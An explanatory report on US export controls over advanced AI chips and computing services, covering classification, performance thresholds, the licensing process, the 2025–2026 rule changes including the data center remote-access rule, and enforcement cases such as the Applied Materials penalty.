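# Export controls on AI chips and models: enforcement against firms and the balance between national security and commercial interests

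## What is an export control, and how does it reach an AI company?

An export control is a rule that requires a government license before certain goods, software or technical knowledge may go to foreign countries or foreign people. Governments have long used such rules for weapons and for "dual-use" items, civilian products that also have military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence, mainly to limit what companies based in China can build. American firms design the leading AI chips and develop the leading models, so US rules determine much of what the rest of the world can buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

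The controls have grown since 2022, though not steadily, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips and some AI models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS opened a route for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. In November 2026 it issued a rule extending the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers.

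### The law behind the licenses

BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the annual defense bill. The act covers both an item's export from the US and its later movements abroad. A *reexport* takes an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its holder or use within the same foreign country. ECRA also lets BIS keep a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy, according to the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The act exempts BIS from the requirement, which binds most US agencies, to publish a draft rule and invite comments before the rule takes effect. BIS's rules under the act are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

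The motto at the foot of the agency's press releases, among them the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits BIS to national security, foreign policy and economic objectives all at once. It offers no way of trading one against another. (The odd phrase in that title comes from an executive order under which federal documents now write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence.)

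An item can need a license because of what it is. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the field, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter gives the type of item, such as A for equipment, D for software, or E for technology, meaning the know-how to develop or produce something. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, servers that contain them under 4A090, and the know-how behind the chips under 3E001. Goods with no entry go into a residual class called EAR99 and seldom need a license. The exporter has to check the destination as well as the number, because a chip that needs a license for China may not need one for a Japanese company in Japan.

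An item can also need a license because of who receives it. BIS imposes this requirement mainly through the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that cannot receive controlled items without a license. In September 2025 BIS extended the listings to affiliates of some listed organizations, but it suspended that change in November 2025 and has since prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. For now, a listing does not automatically cover unnamed affiliates. As of mid-July 2026, BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count reported by S&P Global (2026).

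The remaining ground for requiring a license is how the item will be used. A chip too weak to fall under 3A090 can still need a license if the seller knows that it will go into a supercomputer in China. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask.

### How the rules measure a chip

To decide whether a chip belongs under 3A090, the regulations use a number called total processing performance (TPP):

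TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Neural networks consist largely of these operations. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of bits in each number, and multiplying by it allows a chip that does many small operations to be compared with one that does fewer large ones.

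Nvidia's specifications for the H200 list about 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips zeros, but the regulation counts performance without it. This halves the figure to 1,979 trillion operations, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, which count as two operations each. The TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same result because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

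*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 Federal Register rule that divided 3A090 into its present main paragraphs, set the principal threshold at a TPP of 4,800. The H200's TPP is more than three times that. A second threshold, 21,000, matters for sales to China. It appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule that lists the H200 as an example of a chip below it. Nvidia's newer B200 performs roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, above both thresholds.

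TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits how fast it can run a large model. The January rule therefore added a separate ceiling on memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, which is above the H200's bandwidth of about 4,800.

### One sale, from order to decision

Suppose a US company wants to sell servers containing H200 chips to a cloud provider in Shanghai. It first classifies the servers, which fall under 4A090 because of their TPP. If it is unsure, it can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer. It then checks the destination. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, so the sale needs a license.

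The seller then checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List and where its ultimate parent company is headquartered, because the chip rules treat a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt or Dubai much like the parent. The seller also has to consider whether the order makes sense. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises sellers to be wary of customers with no business history, payments from companies that don't appear on the shipping documents, and data centers without enough electricity, cooling or floor space for the chips ordered.

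The application goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose *Part 750*, the chapter of the EAR on licensing, sets the timetable. BIS has nine days from registering the application to check the papers and either decide the case itself or send it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Energy is concerned mainly with nuclear proliferation, Defense with national security and regional stability, and State with both of these and several other grounds. The license policy for AI chips is in the regional stability section, so Defense has a strong claim to be heard. A department that recommends denial must cite the law and the regulation that support it. A department that makes no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection.

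If the departments disagree, the case climbs:

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy advise | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14, plus 5 to appeal | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11, plus 5 to appeal | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board, under the Commerce Secretary | Majority vote | 11, plus 5 to appeal | 90 |
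| President | The President | None set | |

The stages add up to 90 days, the government's deadline for settling a case or referring it to the President. A case can take much longer, because the count pauses while the applicant answers questions, US officials check the buyer abroad, or a foreign government considers giving assurances. Only an official in a Senate-confirmed post can appeal a case to the Advisory Committee, and only the head of a department can appeal it further, which gives departments a reason to drop small disagreements. In a large one, the other departments can outvote Commerce.

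In December 2025, Commerce sent H200 applications through this process, giving the three departments the usual 30 days to respond, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. An official said the review was "not some perfunctory box we are checking." Reuters added that the final decision rested with President Trump. Under Part 750, a case reaches the President only when a department head escalates a dissent to him. But Trump had publicly promised these sales before the departments began their review.

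A license covers only the items, parties and uses in the application, and a false statement voids it from the day of issue. If BIS intends to deny a license, it notifies the applicant and gives its reasons as far as security allows. The applicant then has 20 days to respond. Shipping without a required license exposes the seller to civil and criminal penalties.

The Shanghai sale's chance of approval depends on the review policy, which sets officials' starting position on a license application. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Under *case-by-case review*, they weigh the facts without a default answer. The seller needs a license under either policy. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United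 States to buyers in China and Macau, provided that the seller meets a list of conditions. One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample of each shipment. The agency expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A presumption of denial therefore prevents some sales that don't appear in the refusal statistics, because the companies never apply.

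### A chip from Taiwan, a seller in Singapore

American companies design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them, and the firm that sells the finished servers may be in Singapore. US law still applies to this trade through the foreign direct product rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out in several versions.

The version of the rule for advanced computing sets two tests for an item. First, the item must be an advanced chip, a computer containing one, or a closely related product. Second, it must be either the direct product of certain US-controlled technology or software, such as chip design programs, or made in a factory where even one "major component" is itself the product of such American technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines. Because leading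 chip factories all depend on some American tools, practically every advanced AI chip meets the second test.

The remaining test is the item's destination. In the 2024 text, it covered a set of listed countries, plus companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever they operate. The AI Diffusion Rule made the scope worldwide, and BIS kept that change when it repealed most of the rest of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

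A chip that passes these tests is "subject to the EAR," meaning that US rules apply to it, but whether a shipment needs a license still depends on the chip's classification, destination, buyer and use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Singapore to the destinations that require a license, so the Taiwanese-made servers now need one to go there unless the buyer is a US-headquartered company. If the Singapore firm later sends them to Shanghai, that is a reexport, and the firm must apply to Washington for a license even if it has no American office or staff. Its application is less likely to be approved than a US seller's application to send the same chip to the same customer, because the January 2026 policy left reexports of the H200 to China under a presumption of denial.

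The Entity List has its own direct product rules. For organizations listed with certain footnotes, US jurisdiction covers a much broader range of foreign-made goods than AI chips, even when the organization is only an intermediary in the deal.

### Know-how, employees and private letters

An AI company can make an export without shipping anything. If it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, called a *deemed export*. For example, a chip designer in California who shows 3E001 production know-how to a Chinese colleague on a work visa has made a deemed export to China. US citizens, permanent residents and refugees with protected status do not count as foreign persons. A foreign engineer merely working beside a controlled server does not create a deemed export, because the rule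 covers technology and source code. If a company already holds a license to receive technology, Part 750 normally extends the license to its permanent foreign employees at the licensed site, unless BIS has added a condition against particular nationalities.

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an *is-informed letter*. The company then needs a license for the transaction specified in the letter, even if the published rules didn't previously require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* traces this power to ECRA's provisions on activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip and equipment sales to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule. In June 2026, it used one against two models from the AI developer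 Anthropic.

A letter takes effect as soon as the company receives it. A published rule can take effect nearly as fast because BIS doesn't have to seek public comment first. The agency filed the November 2026 rule on November 16, the rule applied from November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Drafting a rule and reaching agreement on it beforehand takes longer. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule.

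BIS can impose restrictions by letter without much of this process. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters need no formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy, S&P Global reported. Those departments have the right to review any license application under the EAR, so they get a say only if the company applies for a license, when the restriction is already in force.

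The government does not publish the letters, so competitors may not learn what it has forbidden or why. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected at the same hearing that BIS was making major policy through private letters instead of writing open rules that bind every company equally. Secrecy is useful when a public notice would prompt a Chinese buyer to rush its orders or switch suppliers. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a product already on sale to the public, because every customer notices at once when it is withdrawn.

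## Which AI chips and computing services are restricted now?

As of December 2026, sellers need a US license to send advanced AI chips to China and other countries that the US government considers security risks. They also need one to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates, and most buyers in five more countries where US officials fear *diversion*, the movement of lawfully sold chips to forbidden buyers or uses. Since November 19, 2026, the requirement has also covered chips for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS added these requirements over four years, usually after companies had found a way around the previous one.

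### How the rules grew, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022, BIS began requiring licenses to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. The rule also covered chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, according to the 2023 Federal Register notice. It applied to a chip only if the chip was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections and almost the same computing power.

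BIS removed the connection test in October 2023. The package closed loopholes in the first rule, by the agency's own account in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary. Computing power now decided whether a chip needed a license, together with a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

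A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 still falls under 3A090.a, the strictest category, if its performance density is at least 5.92. Without this test, a buyer could combine many small, efficient chips to do the work of one large one.

The 2023 rule also covered more buyers. Chinese companies had been able to buy through offices abroad, so BIS extended the license requirement to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. BIS also added the countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which then included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

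A Malaysian company buying chips for itself still needed no license. Chips could therefore go to much of Southeast Asia in any quantity, and US officials had little way to learn who used them or where they went next. The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It required licenses worldwide, with exceptions for buyers in countries that raised no security concern, according to the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. About 18 close allies kept nearly free access. Most other countries received a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200 chips. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H200s, did not count toward the quota, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

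The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, complained that the government had written the rule without formally consulting the industry. It called the rule "poorly calibrated" and rejected the government's assurance that most AI technology would be unaffected (SIA, 2025). Partner governments also protested. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months, and Morrison Foerster notes that in the meantime nobody could be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

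### Did Chinese subsidiaries need a license after May 2025?

The uncertainty was greatest for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the section of the regulations that contained the 2023 requirement for these subsidiaries. Compliance staff at distributors began to ask whether the older requirement was also suspended if BIS was not enforcing the new text. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. Its author argued that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips without restriction, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

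BIS replied two days later, in guidance dated May 31, that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" when the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent, is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a license to receive Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. BIS maintained that it had enforced this requirement continuously since November 2023.

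Lawyers interviewed for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) saw the guidance as a clarification rather than a new restriction, but China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump administration officials spent the week arguing over whether their own policy had created a loophole, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

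BIS has the better argument on the text of the regulations. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, and its worldwide license requirement covered a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia. But a seller who had heard BIS announce that it would not enforce the rule had some reason to think the sale was safe. The question no longer affects new sales, but it could still affect sellers who shipped without a license between May 2025 and May 2026, because the guidance gave them no amnesty.

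### Why renting was different from buying

The guidance dealt with companies that buy chips. A Chinese developer could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian or Japanese data center and use them over the internet, which is known as *remote access*. Liu reported that Chinese technology firms had turned to data centers in Southeast Asia as they lost access to Nvidia's best products at home.

In 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The reasoning is that export law governs the movement of items, and the chip stays where it is when a customer receives the results of a computation.

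Many people in Washington thought that only Congress could change this. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority, which would add remote access to ECRA (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). In June, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) was still urging its passage, arguing that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for such use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had advised in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* that BIS could act under its existing powers, but only by controlling what US persons may do. CSET added that such controls would depend heavily on how well cloud companies knew their customers.

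In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took another approach to limiting remote access, applying a license requirement to the chips rather than to the rental contract. A supplier now needs a license to send chips to a data center that it knows will rent too much computing power to Chinese companies. BIS said it aimed to bring protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments.

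### The data center rule of November 2026

Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips within a foreign country when three conditions hold together:

- The chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power.
- That power will go, directly or indirectly, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
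- The company making the shipment or transfer has "knowledge" of this at the time.

The requirement covers chips under 3A090, servers under 4A090 and related products, software and technology, but not separately sold high-bandwidth memory. BIS reviews applications case by case. It wants to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models that could help with weapons design, cyber-espionage or disinformation. The requirement applies only to exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover chips that an American company buys and installs in the United States, even if a Chinese customer rents them.

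"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as elsewhere in the regulations, so a supplier who sees strong signs that a tenant is Chinese cannot claim not to have known. The word "indirectly" means that if a Singapore reseller rents the chips and sublets them to a developer in Hangzhou, the developer's use counts. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to check who owns and controls their customers.

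**Linked data centers.** BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data, even if they are far apart. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips between linked buildings.

**Later changes of use.** The requirement also applies after the chips have arrived. If an operator bought them for local customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a license first. The change of use counts as an in-country transfer even if the chips don't move. Whoever makes the change must get the license, even if they had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign product doesn't avoid the requirement. Foreign-made goods are usually exempt from US rules if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of their value, but Morrison Foerster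 explains that BIS has removed that exemption here.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions," which presumably means they could lose access to new chips. If departments disagree on an application, it can take 90 days to reach the President, so even an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline.

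The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could be valuable to Chinese shopping and social media companies, which run such systems on a large scale. But its limits are hard to enforce, because a tenant can switch the same chips from recommending videos to running a language model, and checking who owns the tenant won't reveal the change.

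### Five more countries, and the chip factories

The November rule also requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Lutnick can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and Entity List designations.

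Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country requirement. To qualify, they must report the shipments monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in all five countries, since they can expand without waiting for a license. They must still follow the rule on Chinese tenants.

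The rule also concerns Chinese companies that design their own chips and pay a *foundry*, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, to produce them. A foundry may know what a chip will do only from what the designer says. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to assume that a processor made with advanced techniques is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise.

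They had three ways to do so, according to an April notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). The designer could be on BIS's list of approved companies, the packaging company could be on a similar list, or the designer could meet the criteria for an "authorized" company. The November rule leaves fewer of these options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized if they or their parent companies are based in places that need a license for AI chips, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. A Singapore company designing an ordinary processor may therefore have more to prove before a Taiwanese factory can ship it.

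BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions and its control on AI model weights. It restored the earlier requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach over foreign-made chips and an exception that helps companies move chips between countries during manufacturing.

### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese tenant

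The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is easier to picture as a number of chips. Dividing it by the H200's TPP of 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 chips stay below the threshold and the 758th crosses it. Newer chips reach it sooner:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 334 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | 86 |

The Rubin figure is an estimate based on the training speed Nvidia announced in January 2026, which was 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 chips, so two racks would exceed the threshold.

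Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data center in Johor with 1,000 B200 chips. The chips arrived in 2025, when BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for Malaysia. A Chinese AI developer began renting 300 of them that year. Its share is 300 × 36,000 = 10,800,000 TPP, so the arrangement needs no license. The other 700 chips don't count as long as they serve customers without Chinese parent companies.

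In January 2027 the developer asks to rent 100 more chips. That would raise its share to 400 chips, or 14,400,000 TPP, so the Malaysian company needs a license before it agrees, even though the chips are already in the building. If the developer had been renting all 400 before the rule came out, the company would have until February 17 to get a license for the existing service.

The answer is the same if the extra 100 chips are in Thailand and the two sites work as one system. If the sites work separately, each stays below the threshold.

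Now suppose the Malaysian company wants to buy 500 new chips. Its supplier needs a license even if every tenant is Malaysian, because Malaysia is one of the five countries. The Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company could receive the same chips without a license if the supplier files the reports. But the supplier would still need a license if it knew the chips were for a data center where a Chinese tenant will have 400 B200s. Since 2023, a Chinese-owned data center in Johor has needed a license for any number of advanced chips.

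### What companies and lawyers dispute

Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites. The threshold is tiny compared with the clusters of leading American developers, which contain hundreds of thousands of chips. It is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary foreign buyer import each year without a license.

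A developer could still train a large model while staying under the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 to train V3, its main model of late 2024. The H200 computes at about the same speed, so 757 of them could supply those hours in about five months. TPP measures the speed of the chips, not how long a customer uses them. A developer that rents 700 H200s for a year therefore stays under the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a week exceeds it and gets far less computing done.

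The rule for linked sites has a similar weakness. Training a large model requires many chips in constant communication, so splitting them between unconnected buildings makes training significantly harder. But running a finished model for customers takes only a few chips per copy, so a Chinese company could serve many users from several separate sites, each below the threshold. Operators have a reason to arrange their business this way, and Morrison Foerster advises those with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It is also unclear whether unrelated Chinese tenants count together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to access by "an entity" and in others to "companies," which could produce different totals for a data center with many small Chinese customers.

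The most consequential dispute may be over whether earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. BIS included statements about their legal status in the rule. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable." The obvious way to contest them is to cite the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, since a data center that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2024 could point to BIS's own view that such a service was outside its rules. The deadline for existing services also fits better with a new restriction than with one that operators had been breaking for years.

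That defense is limited because the opinions concerned the computing service, not the delivery of the chips, which could still have needed a license, for instance if the data center belonged to a Chinese group. In May 2025 BIS also warned that supplying chips to a data center could require a license if the supplier knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An operator with an ordinary commercial tenant and no Chinese owner has a much stronger case. If its defense failed, it could face penalties for services it sold before November 2026, in addition to needing a license from now on.

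## What happens to firms that break the rules?

BIS can warn a company, fine it, order it to audit itself or bar it from US exports, all without going to court. Only the Justice Department can prosecute. Most cases end in a warning or a negotiated fine, neither of which usually requires BIS to prove that the company knew it was breaking the law.

### The sanctions and what the government must prove

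| Sanction | Who imposes it | What the government must prove about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | BIS | Nothing; BIS only has to believe that a violation may have occurred |
| Civil penalty | BIS | Usually nothing beyond the violation itself |
| Compliance audits | BIS, normally in a settlement | Nothing more than for a civil penalty |
| Denial order | BIS | Usually nothing more than for a civil penalty |
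| Criminal fine or prison | A federal court | That the defendant acted willfully, beyond reasonable doubt |

The maximum civil penalty for each violation of ECRA is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. A company is liable even if it honestly believed it needed no license. But knowledge matters in a civil case when the license requirement depends on it. Under the November 2026 data center rule, for example, BIS would have to prove that the supplier knew, in the regulations' broad sense of the word, about the Chinese tenant.

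In a criminal case, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not that the defendant knew which rule it broke. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Courts can also confiscate the proceeds and fine a company up to twice its gain.

A denial order bars a company from taking part in exports covered by US rules, and bars everyone else from supplying it with American goods. BIS often suspends the order as long as the company meets certain conditions. In April 2018 it activated a suspended order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, for lying about how it had disciplined staff. ZTE could no longer buy American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then supported a deal in which ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, and BIS lifted the order in July.

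### Applied Materials and the Korean detour

Applied Materials, a California company, is one of the world's largest manufacturers of chipmaking machines. Between 2016 and 2020 it sold 180 of them to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip foundry, for about $1.4 billion. The case concerned ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

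In spring 2020, Applied Materials' trade staff expected new restrictions on SMIC and began planning what they called a "dual-build" process, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. A factory in Gloucester, Massachusetts, would partly build the equipment, and a subsidiary in South Korea would finish it, test it and send it to China.

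On September 25, 2020, BIS sent Applied Materials an is-informed letter requiring a license to supply SMIC with certain equipment. The next day, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. In December, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the license requirement to everything subject to US export rules. Applied Materials requested licenses to ship directly from Massachusetts, but it feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while BIS considered the requests, and it sent the first shipment through South Korea in March 2021. By June 2022, it had made 54 such reexports. BIS counted these and two attempted reexports as 56 violations, involving equipment worth $126,250,150.

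The company's trade staff believed that the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. Customs officials use that test to decide a product's country of origin when they set tariffs. A foreign-made machine would have been outside US rules if controlled American parts made up no more than 25 percent of its value. The staff wrote a checklist that relied heavily on hours of labor in South Korea. When an order met the checklist's criteria, they manually overrode the software that blocked shipments to SMIC.

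BIS replied that the phrase "substantial transformation" appears nowhere in the export regulations. Production had started in the United States, and nearly all the remaining parts, including foreign ones, had gone from Gloucester to South Korea to fill SMIC's orders. For some models, one module just sat in storage in South Korea. In BIS's view, the equipment remained American, so sending it on to China was a reexport that needed a license.

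The defense had some basis. The law firm Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) notes that the regulations define neither "U.S. origin" nor "foreign made," and that many companies had used the customs test instead. BIS still has not explained how much work abroad would make a product foreign made. But Applied Materials had received a letter about this customer and had license requests pending, so it had good reason to ask BIS before relying on its own theory.

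Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252,500,300, exactly twice the value of the equipment. It must also audit its China business for 2026 and 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed a three-year denial order but suspended it, and can activate it if the company misses the payment or an audit. A new violation isn't listed as a trigger, although BIS could punish one separately. The employees and executives responsible have left the company, according to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The agency called the penalty its second-highest ever, which seems to leave out ZTE's $1 billion penalty.

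The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations of Applied Materials without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026). BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules, which would have made a willful violation hard to prove.

The case matters for AI because China can make its own AI chips if it has the machines. SMIC can produce 7-nanometer chips, a fairly advanced generation, and makes Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. SMIC told Applied Materials that a shortage of implanters was delaying the expansion of one of its Beijing subsidiaries. But BIS did not link the 54 machines to AI chips, and SMIC also makes much older types of chips, so the machines may have been used for those.

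### What raises or lowers a penalty

Under guidelines that BIS revised in 2024, the penalty depends mainly on whether the violation is egregious and whether the company reported itself. For an ordinary violation, the starting point is up to half the transaction value if the company reported itself and up to the full value if it did not. For an egregious violation, it is up to half the legal maximum if the company reported itself and up to the full maximum if it did not. Officials then adjust the figure for factors such as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance program.

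Exyte, a German engineering company, also supplied SMIC. Its Shanghai subsidiary arranged for Chinese distributors to deliver 884 flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar items to a SMIC plant in Beijing. All were EAR99 goods, which seldom need a license, but these did because SMIC was listed, even though they never crossed a border. The subsidiary hadn't realized this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*. Exyte investigated, reported itself and in January 2026 agreed to pay $1.5 million. The maximum penalty was more than $5 million, and Edwards (2026), in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, attributes much of the difference to the self-report.

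Between 2015 and 2021, Cadence, a California company that makes chip design software, supplied China's National University of Defense Technology under the name of a front organization. BIS had listed the university over its supercomputer work. Cadence employees in China knew who the real customer was and hid it from colleagues. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties.

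Bosch, the German engineering group, agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million over $72 million in sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). Because it cooperated, it became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei.

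| Company | Sales at issue | Penalty | Penalty ÷ sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence (2025) | about $45 million | over $140 million | about 3.1 |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Exyte (2026) | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.53 |
| Bosch (2026) | $72 million | $36 million | 0.50 |
| Seagate (2023) | over $1.1 billion | $300 million | under 0.28 |

*$253M Settlement Raises the Bar on Re-Exports* (McBride and Dibble, 2026) attributes the size of the Applied Materials penalty to the sensitivity of the customer, the value and duration of the sales, the internal emails and a wish to deter others. The customer can't be the main reason, because Exyte also supplied SMIC and paid about a quarter as much per dollar of sales. The clearest differences are that Exyte reported itself and that Applied Materials left a written record of planning around a restriction.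 Seagate fits this pattern badly, because its penalty was low relative to its sales. That may reflect the size of the sales, since twice their value would have been $2.2 billion.

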